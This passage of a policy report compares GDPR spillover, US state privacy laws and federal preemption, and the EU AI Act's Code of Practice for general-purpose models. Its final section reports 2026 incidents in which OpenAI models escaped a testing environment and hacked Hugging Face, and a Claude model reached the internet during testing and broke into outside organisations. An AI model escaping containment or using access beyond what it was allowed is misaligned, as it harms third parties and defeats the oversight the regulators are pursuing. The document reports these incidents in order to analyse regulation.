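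Facebook also promised new privacy protections to everyone, but it changed which company would be legally responsible for them. Its Irish subsidiary had provided the service to users outside the United States and Canada, and the GDPR covers companies established in the EU even when their users live elsewhere. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of these users to terms with its American company. A user in Kenya might still see the same privacy settings as one in Spain, but would have no European regulator to enforce them. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) reports that some commentators thought Facebook made the change mainly to avoid such enforcement.

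Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on. Europeans did have to opt in, but the feature was on by default for many Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission listed this among the misconduct that led to its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. American regulators can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise even if no American law required the company to make it.

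### Trackers on 110,000 websites

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, checking about twice a month which other companies' servers each homepage contacted. Websites contact outside servers to load advertisements, videos or visitor counters, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. The average site contacted 15.6 outside domains, of which 6.7 set a cookie. The table shows the change immediately after the GDPR took effect.

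| Website's location | Its audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row, which covers about 62 percent of the sites, is evidence that the law changed behaviour beyond its legal reach, but the change was small and didn't last. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies also returned to its old level, then fell again late in the year, around the time Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies. Cookie use stayed lower where the GDPR applied.

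The GDPR could affect websites anywhere, so Peukert and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison and relied on the timing of the change. The reason owners removed trackers is also uncertain. The law's geographical limits were unclear in 2018, and some owners may have feared that it covered them. Such caution could fade as the limits became clearer, and it would be weak evidence about the cost of running two versions of a site.

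### What companies promised Americans

Most American services did not follow Microsoft's example. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, weekly where possible, from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included the policies that 357 popular sites run by American and other non-EU companies showed to American visitors. Between April and July 2018, these policies grew 17 percent longer on average, compared with 60 percent for policies on European sites.

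A longer policy doesn't necessarily give Americans more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a sample of 150 American policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased. In October 2018 the average policy met 2.98 of the nine requirements for European customers and 1.23 for Americans. Of the 150 sites, 52 met more than half of the requirements for Europeans and 10 did for Americans.

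Companies separated European users from others in different ways. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest gave everyone the same policy, but made the rights to see, correct and delete data conditional on being in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries).

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that the GDPR had much more influence outside Europe. It compared the policies of 177 companies before and after the GDPR, and found that 75 percent used the same policy for their American and European websites. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler said that having a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a company gave Americans GDPR-style terms. She suggested that European staff and in-house lawyers may persuade their American colleagues to take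 the law seriously. Companies were also more likely to extend the protections that cost them least.

### Why the findings differ

These studies measured practices that differ in how easily companies can vary them by country. Trackers are part of a website's code, so when a developer removes one, it disappears for every visitor unless the developer writes a version that keeps it for visitors outside Europe. A single privacy policy is also easier to maintain than two, but a company can add a sentence that reserves a right for Europeans, as Pinterest did. The 75 percent figure is compatible with Frankenreiter's results because Americans can read the same document as Europeans without getting the same rights.

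The samples also differed. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites made most of the cuts in trackers, whereas Frankenreiter studied some of the most visited sites in the United States.

Software is divisible when a company can tell users apart. A website can usually estimate a visitor's location from the device's internet address and offer only the protection that the law there requires. This is profitable only if the company has enough users outside Europe. Suppose a service earns $2 a year more from each user it can track freely, and a separate European version costs $10 million a year to maintain. If the service has 80 million users outside Europe, applying the European rule to them would cost $160 million a year, so it builds the separate version. If it has only one million, the cost would be $2 million a year, so a single version is cheaper.

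Among 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans the same rights as Europeans. The cost explanation predicts that small services would do this more often than large ones. It does fit his finding that sites with a larger share of European visitors were also more likely to extend the rights. He suggests that some companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy.

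A company that extends rights for publicity can withdraw them when the publicity fades. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user request the erasure of personal information. In January 2019, Airbnb limited this right to users "in certain jurisdictions". The Washington Post charged extra for more privacy. ITIF's *GDPR Freeloaders* (2018), a critical commentary from an American think tank, describes the newspaper's European subscription without advertisements or third-party tracking, which cost $30 more than the basic one.

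Companies still treat users differently depending on their location. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. Visits from the EU produced 50.5 percent fewer tracker connections on average than visits from elsewhere, a gap that wouldn't exist if every site applied European rules worldwide. Twenty-eight percent of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that about as many showed none anywhere, and that most of the rest showed them only to visitors in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield", since the law protects Europeans from practices that continue elsewhere.

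Some GDPR duties, such as appointing a data protection officer and creating internal compliance procedures, are harder to apply only to European users. Frankenreiter acknowledges that these duties may have improved companies' practices worldwide in ways that don't show up in privacy policies. An AI developer's safety framework is more like these procedures than like a cookie banner, so it may spread further than user rights did.

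### Similar laws, weaker enforcement

The number of countries with GDPR-like laws depends on how close a match one requires. On a broad measure, 172 countries and autonomous regions had rules by 2024 that restricted or complicated sending data abroad, though not all are as strict as the GDPR. The EU gives other governments a reason to copy the GDPR, because personal data can flow freely to countries whose protection the EU accepts as "essentially equivalent" to its own. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States because American law failed that test.

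Brazil's law closely mirrors the GDPR, and India passed a law in 2023 that requires clear, active consent. But similarity alone doesn't prove copying, since Singapore and South Africa passed their consent-based laws before the EU adopted the GDPR. In the United States, the law professors Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran, whom Frankenreiter quotes, concluded that the GDPR had mostly affected companies and had not led Congress or the states to copy it. California's privacy act, for example, generally lets websites track people until they opt out.

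Even where countries have similar laws, websites often behave differently. South Korea requires prior consent for tracking cookies, yet Help Net Security reports that 75.9 percent of the most popular Korean sites contact at least one tracker and only 1.8 percent show a cookie banner. In Germany, 44.6 percent of popular local sites contact a tracker. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) likewise found that the GDPR reduced tracking cookies, but it detected no measurable effect from Brazil's or California's law.

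Enforcement is one likely explanation. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil's penalties have mostly concerned data breaches, and Yu and colleagues list no major enforcement actions in India, Singapore or South Africa. However, their comparison can't separate enforcement from other differences between countries. Germany and Spain, the only two countries they class as having high enforcement, are also both subject to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive's specific rule on cookies.

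### Changes to the European standard

European courts have tightened the standard without new legislation. In *Planet49*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent to cookies, and that websites must tell users how long cookies last and whether other companies can access them. A German court has since ruled that a banner offering "Accept all", "Accept & close x" and "Settings" doesn't obtain valid consent either.

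Legislators are considering changes that would narrow the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal data for a company that lacked reasonable means to identify the person. For example, if an advertising company held browsing records under code numbers that only another company could match to names, the GDPR might stop applying to the advertising company's use of those records.

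The Commission presented its amendments as technical changes that would lower costs and keep protection the same, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected that definition in the negotiating position it agreed on October 21, 2026. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the current definition but would allow companies to use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. It would also let sites use some cookies without consent, such as those that measure a site's audience. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for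 the German site netzpolitik.org, criticised the position for weakening data protection. Business groups had wanted more simplification, and the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from it.

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only when Parliament has its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June 2026 that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, is divided.

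### The four questions for data protection

Many of the worst companies still break the law. Yu and colleagues review research that found websites setting tracking cookies before asking for consent, or collecting data after the visitor refused. But the rules protect Europeans to some extent. In a test on 36 global sites, a visitor in Germany who ignored the cookie banner had 48.5 percent fewer tracker connections than one who accepted. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy, with compliance costs that weighed most on smaller firms. Google served fewer websites after the GDPR, but its share of the market for web tools rose by about 0.3 percentage points from just under 30 percent, because its competitors lost more.

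There is less evidence on the best companies. Between April and October 2018, 44 of the 150 American sites in Frankenreiter's sample strengthened their promises to American customers and 10 weakened them. Apple, which earns most of its revenue from devices, tightened its browser's limits on tracking four months after the GDPR took effect, although the law didn't require it. These cases give little support to the idea that a minimum stops companies from competing on privacy, at least when customers can see the difference and the company doesn't depend on tracking.

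The written standard became much stricter in 2018, and the courts have since added to it. If the EU now loosens it, a company that follows European rules by choice could immediately relax its practices worldwide, but a country that copied the GDPR would keep the stricter text until its legislature changed it.

Voluntary adoption may also affect whether other governments legislate. According to Davis, companies that already follow European rules could make a US federal privacy law easier to pass, or they could weaken the case for one by giving Americans part of the protection reformers want.

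## American state privacy laws and federal preemption

Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Federal statutes cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports, and states write most of the other rules. Every other state passed its own version of California's 2002 law on data breaches. No state has copied California's 2018 consumer privacy act as a whole, and most states that passed consumer privacy laws started from a weaker model first enacted in Virginia.

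### Breach notification

California's 2002 law requires organisations to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has obtained certain personal data about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. The duty depends on where the affected people live, so an Oregon shop must notify its Californian customers.

At first, a company could comply with California's breach notification law by notifying only Californians. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained personal records. It notified about 35,000 Californians. Attorneys general in other states objected, and the company then notified people across the country, about 163,000 in all. Breach notification laws took effect in eight more states that year and in another 19 in 2006.

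Bellia (2009) recounts that members of Congress introduced an array of privacy bills in 2007, after the retailer TJX disclosed a breach involving at least 45.7 million card accounts, but Congress passed no significant one. Every state had passed its own breach notification law by 2018, when South Dakota and Alabama became the last two to do so, according to Inside Privacy's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

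State data breach disclosure laws appear to have reduced identity theft slightly. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that they cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The paper uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws in different years, it compares changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere.

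The estimate is uncertain. One draft put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. An earlier version with data only up to 2007, which the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, found a reduction of just 2 percent. The later draft also reported that stricter breach laws, such as those that let victims sue, worked no better than weaker ones, but a difference would be hard to detect when the average effect is so small.

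Breach notices can reduce identity theft because recipients may protect themselves and companies may improve their security to avoid sending them. But many recipients do nothing. Romanosky and colleagues note that fewer than 10 percent of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring.

Customers may not punish the company either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied 302 Home Depot stores around September 2014, when the public learned that hackers had stolen the details of 56 million payment cards. If customers were leaving, sales should have fallen most at the 188 stores with a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles, but the study found no such difference. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 10 percent, but the number of visits probably didn't fall by more than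 about 5 percent. Breaches can still be expensive in other ways. TJX reported costs of $178 million from its breach.

### The California and Virginia models

California's consumer privacy act took effect in 2020, and voters strengthened it in a ballot measure later that year. Virginia passed its own privacy law in 2021.

| | California, as amended in 2020 | Virginia, as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
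| Employees' data | Covered since 2023 | Exempt |
| What counts as selling data | Exchanging it for money or anything else of value | Exchanging it for money |
| Browser signals that opt a user out of sales | Companies must obey them | No requirement |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | People can limit its use | Companies need consent first |
| How much data a company may collect | What is necessary and proportionate, judged partly by what consumers expect | What is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed |
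| Enforcement | Attorney general and a dedicated agency | Attorney general, who must first give a company 30 days to fix the violation |
| Lawsuits by individuals | For some data breaches | None |

Virginia's rule on sensitive data is the stricter of the two, but most of the other differences favour companies. The definition of a sale matters a great deal in online advertising, where a website may pass data to another company in return for services rather than cash. The limit on collection is also weak, since a company can collect more by disclosing more purposes.

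Industry helped write the weaker model. According to CPO Magazine's *EPIC*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger laws, says big technology companies originally drafted every state model except California's.

By June 2026, 23 states had general consumer privacy laws, as LaCasse reported in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont enacted theirs in 2026, effective in 2027 or 2028. Counts vary because some lists include narrower laws, such as Florida's. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, Solove (2026) finds that the laws have more similarities than differences.

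EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, another advocacy group, graded the 19 laws that existed in January 2025. EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025) reports that eight received an F and none an A. California and Maryland scored higher than the rest. The two groups graded the laws against what they want from a privacy law, including strict limits on data collection and a right to sue. They assessed the text of the laws rather than their effect on companies.

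Some states that began with the weaker model have since improved it. Connecticut amended its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Vermont then copied much of the improved version. Vermont's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have banned the sale of sensitive data and created a limited right to sue, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* ranks Vermont's 2026 law among the broadest in the country, although EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against it and hold out for stronger protections.

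The two California laws probably spread differently because the 2018 law cost companies more. A company pays for breach notices only after a breach, but limits on selling data can reduce its advertising revenue every day. Companies therefore had more reason to fight the 2018 law, and they could offer legislators a milder bill that still counted as a privacy law.

### Federal privacy laws that set floors and ceilings

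The federal health privacy rules, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), override a conflicting state law only if that law protects patients less. They apply to health care providers, insurers and their contractors. Texas extended similar duties to many other organisations that handle medical information. In 2023 Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act, which protects health data collected by apps and other businesses outside HIPAA.

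The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 also sets a floor. It lets a bank share a customer's data with outside companies unless the customer objects, but states may require stronger protection. North Dakota already required the customer's consent. Its legislature replaced that rule with the federal standard in 2001, and voters restored the consent rule the next year by almost three to one. California passed its own consent rule in 2003.

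Yet states have often stopped at these floors, as many did with federal pollution limits. Solove notes that all the general state privacy laws exempt data covered by federal laws such as HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley. No federal ceiling required these exemptions.

Parts of the Fair Credit Reporting Act do set a ceiling. In 1996 Congress temporarily barred states from regulating several subjects, including how companies under common ownership share data, and in 2003 it made the bar permanent. California's 2003 financial privacy law gave customers the right to stop a bank from sharing their data with its sister companies. Banks sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Act overrode this right for the kinds of information used in credit reports.

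States kept their power over credit matters that Congress had not regulated. From 2003, Californians could freeze their credit reports, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their name. Most other states passed similar laws, and in 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide, replacing the state rules.

The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode a stricter California law that would have banned advertisers from sending unsolicited commercial email without the recipient's consent. Both laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2004. CAN-SPAM lets companies send such email until the recipient objects, and that basic rule hasn't changed since. States may still punish false or deceptive messages. In 2025 Washington's supreme court held that the state's ban on misleading email covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, such as a claim that a sale is about to end.

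Schwartz (2009) argued in *Preemption and Privacy* that Congress should not pass a general privacy law that displaces the laws for particular industries and blocks stronger state rules. He expected such a law to end useful state experiments and then become outdated, because Congress would rarely amend it. He preferred federal laws for single industries, which can consolidate what states have already tried. Congress did this with credit freezes. The federal spam law fits his warning about outdated statutes, since its consent rule has not changed. State experiments can also produce weak laws. EPIC's grades suggest that many states adopted a model that requires little of companies.

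### Why the federal bills failed

Congress has disagreed about preemption since at least 2019, when Roger Wicker and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote rival privacy bills. *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws* (2020) notes that Wicker's draft would have replaced state laws, while Cantwell's would have kept stronger state laws in force and let individuals sue.

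The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws in return for limits on data collection and a restricted right to sue. A House committee approved it 53 to 2. But House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it didn't guarantee the same protections as California's law, and the full House never voted on it.

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican committee chair in the House, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which also included broad preemption. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer quoted by Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, says some past efforts failed because lawmakers from California and other states wouldn't give up their existing laws. House Republican leaders also opposed the 2024 bill's right to sue, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after its drafters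 removed protections against discrimination. The committee cancelled its vote on the bill that June.

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and would require consent for sensitive data. Individuals couldn't sue under it, and it would override all state laws related to its provisions. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the Democrat Frank Pallone said at a June hearing that the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to delete their records from every data broker in one step. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because it would stop the state from responding to new technologies with stronger laws.

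The bill would limit data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. Most states that followed the Virginia model use the same words. If the bill passed, this standard, which companies helped spread through the states, would become the national maximum and replace California's stricter one.

Congress seems unlikely to pass a general privacy law soon. In September 2026 Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the chance of one passing by the end of the year "vanishingly small". The timing may also be poor. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to preempt state laws after they have started to conflict but before they become entrenched, and twenty-three states now have a law to defend. Those laws are mostly similar, so companies also have less to gain from replacing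 them than they would if the laws differed widely.

### Interviews with privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, asked why some companies do more for privacy than the law requires. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain, bringing the total to almost one hundred interviews.

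American companies faced few detailed privacy rules outside industries such as health and finance. But the FTC could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and nobody could predict exactly what it would object to next. So a company couldn't comply once and be done, as it could if the law only required it to file a form. It needed someone to anticipate objections and influence products before their release. The privacy officers said that this uncertainty, and the bad publicity from breach notices, gave them influence over senior managers.

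Bamberger and Mulligan concluded in *Privacy on the Ground* that companies in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous, had the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to concentrate on compliance procedures. This fits the warning in *From Principles to Rules* that specific requirements can lead to box-ticking. Ambiguous rules still need enforcement, because a privacy officer would struggle to persuade a company to act on a vague duty that no regulator enforces.

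Interviews can show how managers think the law affects them, but they are poor evidence of how much it improves privacy. Peers had named the American officers as leaders in the field, so the officers' answers can't show how an average or careless company responds to a vague rule. The officers also had an interest in describing their work as strategic rather than clerical. Bamberger and Mulligan partly corrected for this by interviewing engineers at the same companies, as well as regulators and other privacy practitioners.

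The comparison between countries is even weaker. The five countries differ in much more than the wording of their privacy laws, and strong management isn't the same as less intrusive use of data. Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012 when it committed the violations behind its $5 billion settlement. In that case, an open-ended duty and a real enforcement threat didn't prevent serious misconduct.

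### Companies, standards and other states

The worst companies have often had little to fear from the general privacy laws, because most of these laws leave enforcement to an attorney general with many other duties. Vermont's legislature has said it will consider letting individuals sue if the state doesn't give its attorney general enough money to enforce the law. Private lawsuits have been more effective in Illinois, whose 2008 biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case and shut down its facial recognition system in 2021, although it cited wider public concern as the reason for the shutdown. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a database of faces from online photographs, settled another case by agreeing to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide.

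Some leading companies went beyond their legal duties. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give all its American customers the main rights in California's law, much as it had done with the GDPR. The interviews also suggest that leading companies do more when the law doesn't specify how much is enough. None of this evidence measures whether leading companies relaxed their standards after the state laws passed.

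State standards have mostly become stricter since their adoption. Nine states amended their general privacy laws in 2025, according to FPF's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), and at least five passed further amendments in 2026, adding restrictions in areas including location data and facial recognition. Some breach laws also go beyond California's original idea. McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50* notes that Alabama's law, the last to pass, also requires companies to maintain reasonable security.

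California influenced other states most when its rule cost companies little until something went wrong. Its 2018 privacy law still prompted other states to pass laws that gave their residents new rights. Most of those residents got less protection than Californians did, but their legislatures can still add more.

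## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives member states far less freedom to add requirements than American states have in privacy law, so the safety standard for the most capable models depends almost entirely on what the EU itself requires. The Act states those requirements in a few broad phrases. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out steps for meeting them.

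### Which models the Act covers

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The European threshold therefore covered about six times as many of the tracked models as a threshold of 10^26 would have.

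A compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Better training methods, by contrast, let equally capable models fall below the threshold. If reaching a given level of ability took a third as much computing each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after, well below the threshold.

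The Commission has several ways to correct for this. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A company can also avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Commission can also amend the threshold, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

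### From four duties to a procedure

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Under that chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a company writes a safety framework and then identifies the risks each model poses. These must include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. For each risk, the company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

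The company bases the decision on risk tiers that it defines itself. Each tier must describe measurable capabilities, and there must be at least one tier that the current model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a company might put a model in tier 1 if it can exploit known software flaws, in tier 2 if it can find new flaws in well-defended software, and in tier 3 if it can carry out a whole attack alone. The framework would describe the protections that each tier requires. If tests put a new model in tier 2, the company would have to allow a safety margin because tests can miss abilities. It would also have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

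Since the company decides where the tiers begin and how much risk to accept, the chapter is still largely a planning law. But the Code also fixes some minimums for procedure, including these deadlines for reporting to the AI Office:

| Event | What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts or changes its framework | The full, unredacted framework | 5 business days |
| It releases a model | A report on the model's risks and protections | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
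| One of its most capable models stays on the market | An updated report, unless little has changed | Every 6 months |
| Its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A first incident report | 2 days |
| Its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | A first incident report | 5 days |
| Its model contributes to a death | A first incident report | 10 days |
| Its model contributes to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental rights | A first incident report | 15 days |

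Companies must also let independent evaluators examine their models. After a release, the evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety protections, so they can see what a user could do after bypassing the protections. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Little room for national rules

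Because the Act bars most national restrictions on AI systems, France probably could not follow Illinois in requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors. A stricter European rule therefore has to come from the EU, since no member state can play the role California has played in US car emissions.

This limit applies to governments. Developers may test their models for longer than the Code requires or give more evaluators access, and the Code's recitals encourage them to advance the state of the art. In American legal terms, the Act is close to a ceiling for member states and a floor for companies. Buzbee objects to ceilings because nobody else can make up the shortfall if the central rule is too weak. That objection has some force here, because only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

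### How much of the Code companies already followed

Most of the Code's main headings were familiar to the leading developers. In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Lily Stelling and co-authors compared the Code's safety measures with companies' published policies, and CSIS summarises their finding as "a great deal of alignment". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies' safety frameworks commonly included tests of what a model could do and measures to stop outsiders from obtaining its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

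The match was much weaker in the details. A separate study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework earned about a third of the marks, and the median was 18 percent. The two results are compatible because a framework that promises "regular testing" matches a measure on testing but earns few marks if readers can't tell which tests the company will run or what it will do about a bad result.

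Few companies appear to have met some of the Code's central requirements. Only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism, according to a 2025 Future of Life Institute index cited by CSIS. Companies had done least to honour their earlier voluntary commitments on protecting model weights, according to a study described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies also objected to outside evaluation while the Code was being drafted, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

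Other requirements had no real counterpart in voluntary practice, because they depend on there being a regulator. Before 2025, a company could publish a framework, but no European authority was entitled to an unredacted copy, or to a report within five days of a cyberattack. Neither the commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 nor the model rules Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025 included a full set of such duties. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, likewise found that the Code went beyond current practice on frameworks, reports about individual models and external evaluation.

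The Code therefore turned existing practice into a general outline and demanded more evidence that companies were following it. This goes beyond ratifying what companies already do, which is the worry about a minimum. However, nearly all of this evidence concerns what companies had written down, and a company may test carefully despite a vague framework or ignore an excellent one.

### Who signed

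Nearly all of the best-known Western developers signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

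Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the Code. It must still meet the Act's duties, but has to prove its compliance another way. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

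No major Chinese developer is on the list. One of them, DeepSeek, became known for a cheap, capable model that anyone could download. The Act still covers these developers if they offer their models in the EU, and low sales don't protect them, because the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe, and Europeans could keep using models they had already downloaded. The floor could therefore be weakest for developers that do little business in Europe but whose models Europeans can still use.

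### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

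Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office an early test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI model host Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

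On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to a range of general-purpose model providers, with extra questions for those whose models posed systemic risk. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

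OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining enforcement powers, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

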